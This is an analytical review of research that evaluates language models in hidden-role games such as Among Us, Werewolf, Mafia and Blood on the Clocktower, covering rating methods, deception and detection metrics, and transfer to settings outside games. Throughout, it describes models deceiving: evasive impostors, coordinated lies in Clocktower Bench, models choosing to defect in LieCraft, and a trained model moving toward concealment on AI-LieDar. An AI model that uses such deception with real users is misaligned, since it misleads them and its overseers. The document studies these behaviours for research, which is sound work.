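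That 54% can't be compared directly with, for example, a detection accuracy of 40% in a game with two impostors among six other players. Chance in the game is 33%, so 40% is further above chance than the 54% in lie-detection studies. The tasks also differ. Participants in those studies usually judge isolated statements by strangers, which they can't check. A player can compare stories, review votes and ask questions, but faces people who are trying to mislead the whole group. A player may also identify an impostor without recognising any lies.

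"Human level" is also ambiguous because the people in these studies differ in skill and include novices, crowd workers and competitive players. Bauer reports experts' votes and win rates but no role guesses to compare with the models' accuracy. Human liberals won 44.8% of their games against other people, while the models' win rates come from games against simple programs. Xu, Meng and colleagues conclude that language models alone are insufficient for "human-level role identification", without measuring how well people identify roles.

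Existing data would allow a better comparison. The Mafia games in *CSP4SDG* and *Hidden in Plain Text* come from the same collection, which records every vote and every role. Researchers could calculate how often the human bystanders voted for a mafioso. They could then stop each transcript just before a vote and ask current models, a solver and new human readers to choose from the same living players. All of them would have the same public evidence and the same chance level. If the solver or the people did clearly better than the models, the models would have missed useful evidence in the transcripts.

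## Ranking models by wins, roles and opponents

Most leaderboards for hidden-role games compare models only with each other, based on who won. They usually report Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. An Elo rating summarizes many games in one number, but it also depends on which side a model played, which opponents it faced and how evenly the rules balance the two sides.

### From wins to ratings

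The Elo formula converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected win rate for the stronger player:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports a gap of about 430 points between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when playing Blood on the Clocktower. At that gap, Astra should win about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6, because 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−430 ÷ 400)) is about 0.92. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and a gap of zero gives 50%.

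Every player starts at the same arbitrary rating, often 1500, which changes after each game:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected win rate)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales the change in rating after each game. If *K* is 32, a favourite with a 430-point lead gains 2.5 points for a win and drops 29.5 for a loss.

Ratings from different benchmarks are not comparable, because only the gaps between players in the same pool are meaningful. In *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, the French startup Foaster.ai had seven models play Werewolf, with ten matches for each pair. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 came first with a rating of 1492 and a win rate of 96.7%, which is consistent with 58 wins in 60 matches. In SocialGrid, a rating of 1492 would be just below the starting value.

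Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games. The Bradley–Terry method avoids this by finding the ratings that make the full set of results most likely. Microsoft's TrueSkill updates after each game, like Elo, but also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

### One rating for each side

Every pair of models has to play with the roles assigned both ways. Suppose two equally good models play a game in which impostors win 90% of the time. If model A always plays the impostors, it should win 18 of 20 games, and the formula would put it about 380 points ahead. If the models swap roles after ten games, each should win ten, which correctly shows no difference.

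A single rating can still mislead when the game favours one side. Suppose model A's crewmates win 20% of games against model B's impostors, while B's crewmates win only 1% against A's. If each model plays each role equally often, A wins 59.5% of games, which corresponds to a rating gap of 67 points. But A's odds of winning as crewmates are about 25 times B's, and a method that allows for the impostors' advantage would put A ahead by an average of 279 points per role. The combined win rate leaves out most of this difference because both models win most of their games as impostors.

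A single rating also can't show what a model is good at. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, has two models play each match from both sides. In May 2026 its top two models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had almost the same rating, 1747 and 1743. Kimi won 76% of its games on the good side and 74% on the evil side, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. The two models had played only 34 and 26 matches, so these differences could be chance, and the ratings have margins of error of about 100 points.

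Self-play can't produce a rating, because the two sides are always equally strong. It can also rank impostors backwards. In Mirakhor's self-play games, Llama 3.2 3B had the highest impostor win rate, at 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for the lowest, at 13%. Llama's impostors did well because they faced Llama's crewmates, the worst detectors among the 21 models. Cross-play can avoid this problem by having both models' impostors face the same crewmates.

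### How game balance enters the ranking

Impostors won about 92.7% of the games in SocialGrid's league, an advantage of about 440 rating points. That is slightly more than the rating gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6. All six models therefore had crewmate ratings below the starting value of 1500, from 1441 for GPT-OSS down to 1164 for Gemma 3.

Shindo and colleagues attribute the imbalance to crewmates running out of time before finishing their tasks, which they blame on the models' poor navigation and planning rather than on the rules. If so, the crewmate rating largely measures navigation. GPT-OSS had the highest rating on both maps and was the only model to complete every task with navigation help in games without impostors. Llama 3.1, the most accurate voter, came fourth on both maps.

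The rest of SocialGrid's ranking depends on very few wins. Each model played about 80 games as crewmates on each map. Phi-4-reasoning won roughly two of them (2.6%) on the smaller map and five (6.5%) on the larger one, which moved it from fifth place to third, above two models with 70 billion parameters. Shindo and colleagues cite this change as evidence that social reasoning doesn't improve with size, but a difference of about three wins can't support that conclusion.

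Lopsided games also make ratings less precise. If a model wins half of 80 games against equally rated opponents, its rating has a 95% margin of error of about 76 points. If it wins 7% of them, the margin is about 150 points, and it would need nearly four times as many games to bring that down to 76.

In AmongUs-X, crewmates won 92% to 94% of self-play games with one impostor but only 46% and 65% with two. Adding a second impostor to the four-crewmate game shifts the odds toward the impostors by about 490 Elo points. A researcher could therefore make the same models look like excellent or mediocre crewmates by changing how many players take each role.

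The impostors' win rate depends on the model as well as the line-up. Across models that all played the same four line-ups, it ranged from 13% to 60%. This range counts against Mirakhor's conclusion that the line-up, and not the model's capability, sets the win rate.

### Testing ratings against measured skills

Mirakhor then used 6,798 cross-play games between 20 models to test whether ratings reflect the skills that players are supposed to need. The games covered 74 of the 380 possible pairings of one model's crewmates with another's impostors, with about 92 games per pairing. Whenever two models were matched, each played crewmates in some games and impostors in others.

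Mirakhor rated each model in each role by the logarithm of its win-loss ratio. Mirakhor calls this rating Elo, but unlike a true Elo rating, it ignores opponents' strength. The table shows how ratings in three systems correlated with measured skills.

| Rating system | Crewmate rating and detection skill | Impostor rating and success in lowering suspicion | Impostor rating and survival |
|---|---|---|---|
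| Log of wins over losses | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Under all three systems, impostors' ratings are barely related to their success in lowering suspicion and more closely related to their survival. Mirakhor concludes that any rating based only on wins and losses will fail to measure deception.

The result for crewmates is less stable than Mirakhor suggests. The correlation between rating and detection skill falls from 0.81 to 0.44 with Bradley–Terry, so detection accounts for 19% of the variation in ratings instead of 66%. One likely reason is the choice of opponents. Each model's crewmates faced fewer than four other models on average, and a model that happened to face clumsy impostors would both win more games and detect impostors more accurately. Bradley–Terry removes the effect of weak opponents from the rating. If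 the other two systems gave each model one rating for both roles, that would also weaken the correlation.

The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 20 models. The impostors' 0.22 has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.60, so a moderate relationship between deception and winning remains possible. In the Bradley–Terry row, the difference between crewmates' 0.44 and impostors' 0.19 could easily be due to chance. The belief data come from the same cross-play games as the implausible calibration figures, which is another reason to recheck the correlations from the logs.

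Crewmates' wins were associated with consensus as well as detection. Consensus measures how far crewmates concentrate their votes on one target, and it had a correlation of 0.83 with their log-odds ratings. Crewmates who spread their votes will rarely eject anyone, although they can also agree on the wrong player.

"Survival" is a slightly misleading name for what Mirakhor measured. The score combines the share of the game an impostor stays alive with the share of crewmates it kills:

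score = 2 × kills × survival ÷ (kills + survival)

An impostor that survives to the end and kills two of five crewmates scores 0.57 (2 × 0.4 × 1 ÷ 1.4). Killing crewmates is one of the two ways impostors win, so this score is almost certain to correlate somewhat with their win rate.

### Deceptive efficacy

Mirakhor's measure of success in lowering suspicion is deceptive efficacy. For one impostor in one meeting, it is:

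deceptive efficacy = average over living crewmates of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

Suppose three crewmates' suspicion of an impostor is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 before the discussion and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 afterwards. Subtracting each crewmate's later score from the earlier one gives −0.2, 0 and −0.1, so the impostor's deceptive efficacy is the average, −0.10. A positive value would mean that crewmates, on average, trusted the impostor more after the discussion.

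The average was negative for all 21 models in self-play, from −0.005 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B to −0.167 for Gemma 4 31B. Mirakhor takes this as evidence that the models win as impostors without manipulating beliefs.

A deceptive efficacy of zero is a demanding standard, because even a skilled liar may only be able to slow the rise in suspicion. If crewmates learn anything useful from a discussion, their suspicion of real impostors should go up on average. Suppose listeners start with a suspicion of one third for every player. After the discussion, they assign one half to half of the players and one sixth to the rest, and both numbers are perfectly calibrated. The more suspected group then contains three quarters of the impostors, and average suspicion of impostors has risen to 0.417. That gives a deceptive efficacy of −0.083, close to the benchmark's average of −0.076. The figures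 alone therefore don't show that the impostors' lies failed. A better baseline would be the rise in suspicion when an impostor stays silent or gives a neutral statement.

Deceptive efficacy also depends heavily on the listeners. Across the 21 models in Mirakhor's self-play table, it correlates at −0.75 with detection skill, so models that are better at detecting impostors seem to be worse at deceiving as impostors. Part of this correlation arises because growing suspicion of an impostor lowers deceptive efficacy and raises the crewmates' detection scores. Gemma's score of −0.167 may therefore reflect its crewmates' skill at detection more than its impostors' weakness at deception.

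In the same table, deceptive efficacy and impostors' wins in self-play have a correlation of about +0.65, although Mirakhor's caption describes the relationship as essentially flat. The correlation doesn't show that better lies won the games, because crewmates who detect poorly both lose more often and become less suspicious of impostors. Adjusting for detection skill reduces the correlation to about 0.15, which supports Mirakhor's broader view that wins are a poor measure of deception.

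### Deception and detection ratings in the Among Us sandbox

The 2025 paper *Among Us* reports a Deception Elo, based on a model's results as an impostor, and a Detection Elo, based on its results as a crewmate. Its data come from 2,054 games of five crewmates and two impostors, with players chosen at random from 18 models available in April 2025. After each game, every impostor's rating changed according to the average rating of the crewmates it faced.

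Models trained with reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, mostly had a higher Deception Elo than Detection Elo when each was compared with the average. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models have become better at deception but not at detecting it.

The mixed teams could create some of this pattern, because an impostor is one of two players on its side and a crewmate is one of five. If a side's strength is the average of its members' strengths, replacing one impostor with a model 100 points stronger improves the side by 50 points, while the same change to a crewmate improves it by 20. Detection Elo would then vary less than Deception Elo even if models varied equally in both skills, so strong models would look especially good at deception and weak ones especially bad. Filling a whole side with one model, as SocialGrid and AmongUs-X do, avoids this problem.

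Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also ran 400 games between only two models. Llama 3.3 70B did better as an impostor, and the much smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. This fits their conclusion, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Deception Elo measures winning as an impostor, which in AmongUs-X had little connection with lowering suspicion. Models trained with reinforcement learning may have won by planning their kills better or avoiding witnesses. This could also reconcile the paper with Mirakhor's finding that larger models detect better but don't deceive better, since Mirakhor measured deception through the crewmates' beliefs.

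### Separating three skills in Mini-Mafia

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) simplified Mafia so that they could attribute its outcome to three skills. Their version, Mini-Mafia, has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote, and the town wins if they arrest the mafioso.

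The detective usually accuses the mafioso, who accuses the detective in return, and the remaining villager has to choose between them. Costa and Vicente predict the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, with this formula:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

*m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at revealing what it knows, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If *m* − *d* is −0.6, the detective is more convincing, and the mafioso wins 35% of games when the villager has a *v* of 1 and 23% when *v* is 2. A villager with a *v* of 0 chooses at random, so the mafioso wins half the games.

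Costa and Vicente estimated these numbers for ten models from 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations of models. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with 85.7% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst, with 50.6%, where chance is 50%. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective and revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games. In 69.9% of its games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed that it was the detective, so even a perfect villager would often have had no information to act on. An ordinary crewmate win rate would combine the detective's failures with the villager's.

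The formula predicts results less well than the headline 76.6% reduction in error suggests. That figure compares its Brier score of 0.0073, on combinations left out of the fitting, with the 0.0312 from always predicting 50%. But mafiosi won 35.4% of all games, and always predicting that rate would score about 0.0099 (0.0312 − 0.146²). The formula's error is about 26% lower than that. Random variation over 100 games accounts for roughly 0.002 of the remaining error, so the formula explains about a third of the differences between combinations that any formula could explain.

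Mini-Mafia also shows that speaking order, which is unrelated to skill, can affect a ranking. Detectives won 71.7% of games when they spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall, an advantage worth about 57 Elo points. Mafiosi gained 6.0 percentage points from speaking last, while villagers gained nothing. The effect depends on the game, since impostors in Fu's word game did slightly worse when they spoke later.

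Names mattered less, but surviving players called Bob still won 56.0% of their games, compared with 53.8% for those called Diana, a difference of 2.2 points with a standard error of 0.7. Costa and Vicente also mention a mild gender bias, but the difference of 0.4 points between male and female names is smaller than its standard error. They shuffled names and speaking order, which keeps such effects from favouring a particular model.

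A loss can have several explanations, even in this small game. In one published transcript, a villager played by Claude Sonnet 4 says it is leaning towards believing the detective, then votes to arrest the detective. It may have changed its mind at the last moment, or misread the ballot and named the player it trusted.

### What Clocktower Bench adds

Clocktower Bench, which Patel published in November 2026, covers much newer models. In Blood on the Clocktower, the evil players know each other and protect their leader, the Demon, who kills someone each night. The good players have to execute the Demon. Nearly everyone has a special power, and the good players' powers can give them false information. Players can also talk privately, which lets the evil players coordinate their lies.

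Patel ran 386 games, each with copies of one model on the good team and copies of another on the evil team. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so their 430-point gap represents seven months of progress. In *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish summary of the results, Blanco (2026) adds that Astra is 580 points above GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March. Under the formula, that gap gives Astra a 97% expected win rate.

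GPT-5.4 was among the strongest models in AmongUs-X's self-play games, so that benchmark's findings may not apply to models as capable as Astra. SocialGrid tested even older models. Astra's 580-point lead in Blood on the Clocktower doesn't show how much better it would be at AmongUs-X or SocialGrid, because success in Blood on the Clocktower also depends on handling complicated powers and long private conversations.

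Astra's 92% win rate against Opus 4.6 limits how much its advantage can differ between the good and evil sides. If Astra played each side equally often, it would have to win at least 84% of the games on its weaker side, even if it won every game on the other. According to Blanco, OpenAI's models lead Anthropic's mainly on the good side, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence, and the two are almost level on the evil side. This suggests that current models differ substantially in how well they resist deception, though Blanco gives no separate ratings for the two sides.

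Patel's examples also show evil players coordinating their deception, which goes well beyond surviving unnoticed. In one game, the Demon, played by Astra, pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about evil players. An evil teammate whispered "I'm expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate, and a good player's power then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The good players now trusted the Demon more than anyone else, and the evil team won.

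In this game, the good players voted correctly against the Demon's teammate, so detection accuracy would count their votes as successes even though the evil team wanted them. Trust scores would have shown the damage, because suspicion of the Demon should have fallen sharply after the execution.

In another game, an evil player joined the good players in voting against the current Demon, whose death would make her the new Demon. She also persuaded the Saint, a good player whose execution would make the good team lose immediately, to agree to be executed next if the game continued. Patel chose these games because they were striking, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it.

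A team's win rate is weak evidence of how well its players detect evil ones. A good team may win because several players independently identified the Demon, because one did and the others copied its vote, or because the evil team made an obvious mistake. It may also reason well and lose because its powers supplied false information. The rating also can't show whether Astra's good players distrust the right people or everybody.

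Clocktower Bench's website offers 538 games with every player's reasoning, according to Blanco. Researchers could use them to test whether Astra's higher win rate on the good side comes from better judgments about individual players. They could count how often each good player voted to execute the Demon or another evil player, and compare this with the chance level for the players still alive. They could also cut off the game records before a vote and question several models, as with the Mafia transcripts, scoring trust in the Demon separately from trust in the other evil players.

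## What game results show about social intelligence outside the game

A model playing as a crewmate may vote for impostors far more often than chance would predict. A researcher who concludes that the model would also notice a dishonest colleague is assuming that the votes came from reasoning about the other players, that the game contained the kind of deception a colleague would use, that the skill survives a change of rules, and that finding the dishonest member would help the group. Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. In hidden-role games, researchers know the roles, can repeat a game as often as they like, and can watch agents respond to each other, but these strengths support some of the assumptions better than others.

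### Predicting a player and acting on the prediction

Most tests of theory of mind measure whether a model can say what somebody believes or will do next. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most of these benchmarks are broken, because a model can answer correctly and then fail to use the answer when it has to act. They call predicting others accurately "literal" theory of mind, and adapting one's behaviour to them "functional" theory of mind. We can usually assume that a person who can predict others will use that ability, but we can't assume this of a language model.

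Their simplest example is Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that plays the same move 100 times in a row. The winner of each round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had always played the move that beat its prediction, it would have fallen only 0.05 points per round short of the best possible score. Instead it fell 0.97 points short, about the same as playing at random. A simple program that learns from the opponent's previous moves fell 0.08 short. The models in this experiment are far out of date, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models, but it is still worth testing whether a model acts on its predictions.

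Hidden-role games can test whether agents act on their judgments of trust by comparing their trust scores with their votes. The games are weaker at testing adaptation to new partners, which is the main concern of Riemer and colleagues. To measure how much adaptation a task demands, they take the best strategy against one partner and calculate how much it would lose against another. If it loses nothing, an agent can succeed without noticing whom it is playing with. A researcher could apply this to Werewolf by using talkative werewolves in some games and quiet ones in others. Villagers would then have to work out which kind they were facing before deciding whether an accusation made the accuser look guilty.

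In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) define functional theory of mind entirely by behaviour. An agent has it if its actions are consistent with holding beliefs about what others know and want, updating those beliefs, and using them to make decisions. This definition avoids arguments about whether a program has a mind, but it is a weak requirement, since an agent following a crude rule may act in the same way. Pechon-Elkins and Chun explicitly make no claim that performance in their games generalises to unstructured social interaction.

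The audit also shows how more basic errors can distort results. In the study's first release, a limit on reply length made some models return empty answers, which the program silently replaced with fixed moves. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from this kind of fault. A researcher who had not read the transcripts would have attributed those moves to the models' social reasoning.

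Interactive tests reveal failures that written questions miss. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), two models must independently choose the same answer, and the test varies how much each knows about what the other knows. Models score well on traditional tests, but only frontier models coped with these changes in shared knowledge. Most failures came from errors in tracking who knew what, such as treating private knowledge as if both players had it. A crewmate makes the same mistake if it sees a killing and then argues as though everyone else saw it too.

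### When the most suspicious player is the right answer

In an ordinary hidden-role game, a villager should usually vote for whoever looks most suspicious. An agent that has learned that hesitant players are often werewolves can therefore win without considering what anybody wants. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) calls this the cue-sufficiency problem. To distinguish reading cues from reasoning about motives, Mittal adds a Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out. The Jester tries to look guilty, and both the villagers and the werewolves lose if they eject it.

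With GPT-4.1 in every seat, the villagers won all 11 games without a Jester but only 35% of games with one. If villagers could always identify the two werewolves and the Jester as the three suspects, but couldn't tell them apart, they would win only by ejecting both werewolves before the Jester. The probability of that is 2/3 × 1/2, or 33%, close to the observed rate. Mittal reads the drop as a direct measure of missing theory of mind. The villagers may have been following a cue, as Mittal argues, but a perfect reasoner with no evidence about which suspect was the Jester would also win only about a third of the time.

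The wording of the roles may also have contributed. Mittal describes the villager as voting to exile "a suspected Werewolf or Jester", although exiling the Jester loses the game. If the agents' prompts contain the same phrase, some villagers may have voted to exile the Jester because the prompt told them to.

The werewolves' behaviour is better evidence of a failure to reason about motives. They know who their partner is, so they know that any other suspicious player is either an innocent villager or the Jester. But GPT-4.1 werewolves helped to vote out the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, which made them lose immediately. They still did this when Mittal shuffled the roles between players' names, so they were not just reacting to a particular name. Mittal tested three models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

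A correct judgment about another mind may also come from a process that isn't specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B as it worked through stories about people with false beliefs. Some of its attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world. The same heads did this for out-of-date photographs, which involve no beliefs, and for tasks with no natural language. A good score on such a test is therefore not evidence of a separate faculty for understanding people, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

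Test designers can remove the easiest shortcuts. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark, SimpleToM, that leaves out words such as "sees" and "believes" because models can use them as keywords. Designers of a hidden-role game can similarly keep lists of suspicious behaviour out of the voting prompt.

### Deception on instruction

In most of these games, impostors deceive because their assigned role requires it. Their success shows that a model can deceive when asked, but not whether it would do so unasked. The kind of deception also matters, because crewmates can learn to catch only the kinds that impostors use.

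In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger found that Among Us impostors mostly equivocated, making vague or hedged statements that they could later defend. Across the study's 11 line-ups, crewmates' wins were clearly related to the number of ejections but had almost no relationship with the number of discussions or the length of speeches. Crewmates in these games seldom had an outright lie to catch, so they mostly had to find impostors by noticing evasion or using evidence from the map. This is a different task from telling true statements from false ones, though it may still be realistic, since people also mislead each other by being vague.

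Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for verbal signs of deception in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. They compared 1,394 speeches by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers, leaving out special roles such as the seer, whose talk of inspections would have skewed the comparison. The werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty, but each difference was less than one word per 1,000.

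The most promising cue, emotional language, depended on a single word, *tai*, meaning "too". Removing it reduced the difference between werewolves and villagers from 0.139 to 0.002 matches per 100 words. One werewolf had used *tai* to argue that two matching inspection reports were too much of a coincidence, rather than to express emotion.

The two sides sounded different overall. Five language models guessed a speaker's side from one speech with 60.8% to 70.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. But Cui and colleagues did not check whether any speech was true, and a werewolf's speech can reveal its side even when it is truthful. In another experiment, six models wrote speeches for the same 200 points in real games, first as villagers and then as werewolves told to talk like villagers. They used 0.164 more words expressing certainty per 100 words under the werewolf prompt. Some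 of the differences between the sides may therefore come from being assigned the role, and a detector that learned them might miss an agent that decided to deceive without being told to.

### Letting agents choose

In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five agents secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect at the start of each of three missions. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and identifying defectors, while defectors earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without being caught. The agents play cards, talk, vote on whether to continue and finally accuse someone.

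The ten stories, which include a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company, all use the same rules. Changing the story addresses the "magic circle", game scholars' term for the idea that people inside a game suspend ordinary moral rules. If models deceive only because they recognise a game, they should deceive less when the same rules are presented as a hospital's decisions about patients. The table shows how often five of the 12 models chose to cooperate.

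| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Hospital | Insurance | Average of all ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 79% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 15% | 36% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 29% | 23% | 20% |

In one of the ten stories, cooperating is the unethical choice because it helps complete a crime. Across the eight other realistic stories, the 12 models cooperated 75% of the time on average, compared with 60% in the fantasy quest. Ten of the models cooperated less in the quest, and only the two Gemma models clearly cooperated more. The game-like setting therefore seems to encourage deception in most models, so results from Among Us or Werewolf may overstate how readily models would deceive elsewhere.

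A model's willingness to deceive varies with the game's story and wording. Gemma 3 27B always cooperated as an insurer but defected in 85% of missions set in a financial crisis. Its average of 53% across the ten stories would be useless for predicting its behavior in a new one. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a similar effect in a bluffing game. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original wording and 65–67% when they reframed the game, while Claude Haiku stayed near 59%, so which model appeared more deceptive depended on the wording.

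Olson and colleagues conclude that all 12 models are willing to act unethically. The models have a freer choice than in a game with assigned roles, but defecting still earns extra points, and a prompt full of cards, missions and scores looks like a game. The comparison between stories is better supported than this conclusion, because the rules are the same in each story.

LieCraft also separates willingness to deceive from skill at deception. Claude rarely defected but was the best at sabotage when it did, while Gemini defected in most missions with less success. When Olson and colleagues weakened open models' tendency to refuse requests, the Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, but the altered models were worse at achieving their goals. As in the Among Us study, plain falsehoods were uncommon, making up at most 9% of any model's successful deceptive speech. Most of the rest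 was influencing the discussion or shifting blame.

### Training on three games and testing on three others

If hidden-role games measure a general skill, a model that improves at some of them should also improve at others. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, and keeping Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon for testing.

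The model first learned to imitate moves from games that stronger models had won. It then played one seat in thousands of games and received a reward or penalty depending on whether its side won. No judge rated what it said. The opponent in training and in the main test was Gemma 3 27B, which was much stronger than the model had been before training. Each figure below comes from 360 games, except the average over ten runs.

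| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in the three trained games | Wins in the three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| untrained, with a strategy guide by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| after imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| after learning from wins, main run | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| repeat of the main run | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| ten runs with a lighter version of the training | 75.0% | 45.8% |
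| main run, trained for a third longer | 85.6% | 44.7% |

The main run's score rose from 33% to 81% in the trained games and from 39% to 54% in the held-out games. The first gain is reliable, since every run came close to it. The second is less reliable because the researchers report the main run at the point where it did best in the held-out games, and an identical run stopped at the same point did no better than the model after imitation. The ten lighter runs, which they stopped at a fixed point, all beat the imitation stage. Their average gain of six percentage points is a more cautious estimate of how much learning from wins transfers to a new hidden-role game, and it shows a real effect that is much smaller than the gain in the trained games.

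A new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, revealed a difference between the two sides. This table combines all six games.

| Side and opponent | Wins after imitation | Wins after the main run |
|---|---|---|
| crewmates against Gemma 3 27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| crewmates against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| impostors against Gemma 3 27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| impostors against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The crewmates' improvement carried over fully to the new opponent, but the impostors' improvement didn't carry over at all. The model had apparently learned to deceive Gemma in particular. This is another reason to keep detection and deception scores separate, and it suggests that detection scores are safer to generalise from.

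Some of what the crewmates learned was useful social behaviour. In the held-out games, the share of their votes that named an impostor rose from 47% after imitation to 64%. In Werewolf, seers revealed their inspections more often and villagers voted together more often. Other habits helped win games but are not social skills worth having elsewhere. By the end of the main run, the share of the model's speeches that closely copied earlier ones had risen from 19% to 43%. Such repetition helps a side agree on a target but makes its members less believable.

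Part of the gain in the held-out games also came from learning fairly simple lessons about the rules. A spy in Resistance wins by sabotaging missions, and the share of missions that the model's spies sabotaged rose from 64% to 98%. With longer training, that share fell back to 60%, and the spies' wins fell from 52 of 60 games to 27. This drop and a similar one when the model played the Chameleon account for the entire decline in held-out wins, from 54.4% to 44.7%. The crewmates' votes remained as accurate as before, so the decline doesn't mean that the model became worse at finding impostors.

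Another training study shows that a model can win often without identifying roles reliably. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards a model for identifying roles correctly and influencing other players' votes. As crewmates, the model won between 72% and 96% of its games, depending on the opponent. But against the opponent it beat 96% of the time, its role predictions had an F1 score of only 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

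### Beyond hidden-role games

He, Li and colleagues also tested their models in several kinds of games. Most of the improvement was in hidden-role games, the category used for training. Ratings rose at all three model sizes in these games and at two sizes in bargaining. They did not change significantly in bluffing games, games of social strategy or simple matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

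Their only test outside games uses AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user. Between the imitation stage and the end of the longer run, the share of conversations with outright falsehoods fell from 47% to 31%, while the share with concealment or evasion rose from 27% to 45%. About a quarter of the conversations were truthful at both points, so the model didn't become more honest. Its style of deception did carry over from the games, as it came to prefer claims that are hard to refute. No people took part in any of these tests, so the results don't show whether a trained model would judge human partners any better.

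Most settings outside these games also lack features that make a crewmate's job easier. A crewmate knows that somebody is lying, usually knows how many impostors there are, and can rely on each player's goals staying the same. When a user tells an assistant about a difficult colleague, the assistant has none of these advantages and hears only the user's account.

Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, published in November 2026, comes closer to that situation and still has a known answer. In its simulations, an agent with a hidden motive interacts with several others, one of whom represents a user. The user then describes what happened to an assistant, which has to infer the motive. The researchers chose the motive, so they can mark the assistant's answer, but there is no vote or opposing team. Testing the same models in these simulations and in a hidden-role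 game would show whether the models that best detect impostors are also the best at understanding a user's account.

### An impostor in a group with work to do

Crewmates in a voting game win by removing impostors, so detection helps them almost by definition. A group with a different task might do better to just check its work, without trying to detect impostors. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies such a group using chess, where a strong chess program can score every decision.

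Four agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro choose each chess move together. They are given four unlabelled candidates generated by the chess program Stockfish, ranging from the best move to a bad one. Each agent analyses one candidate, reads the other analyses and recommends a move, and then they vote. In some conditions, one agent is an impostor that argues for a weak move. The agents played 20 games per condition against a version of Stockfish limited to about master level. The reported result is the median score of the final position in centipawns, where 100 is worth one pawn and a positive score favours the agents.

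| What the agents have | No impostor | Weaker impostor | Stronger impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| no warning | +198 | −116 | −284.5 |
| a warning that one of them may be an impostor | +46.5 | +72 | +145 |
| an outside detector's scores for their teammates | +93 | not tested | +30.5 |
| the warning and the scores | +33 | not tested | +31.5 |
| a detector that silently removes suspects | not tested | not tested | +262 |

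A single agent scored 0, so working as a group was worth about two pawns, but a group with one impostor did worse than the single agent. When the researchers replaced the impostor with an honest but weak player, the group still scored +91, so deliberate deception did much more damage than incompetence.

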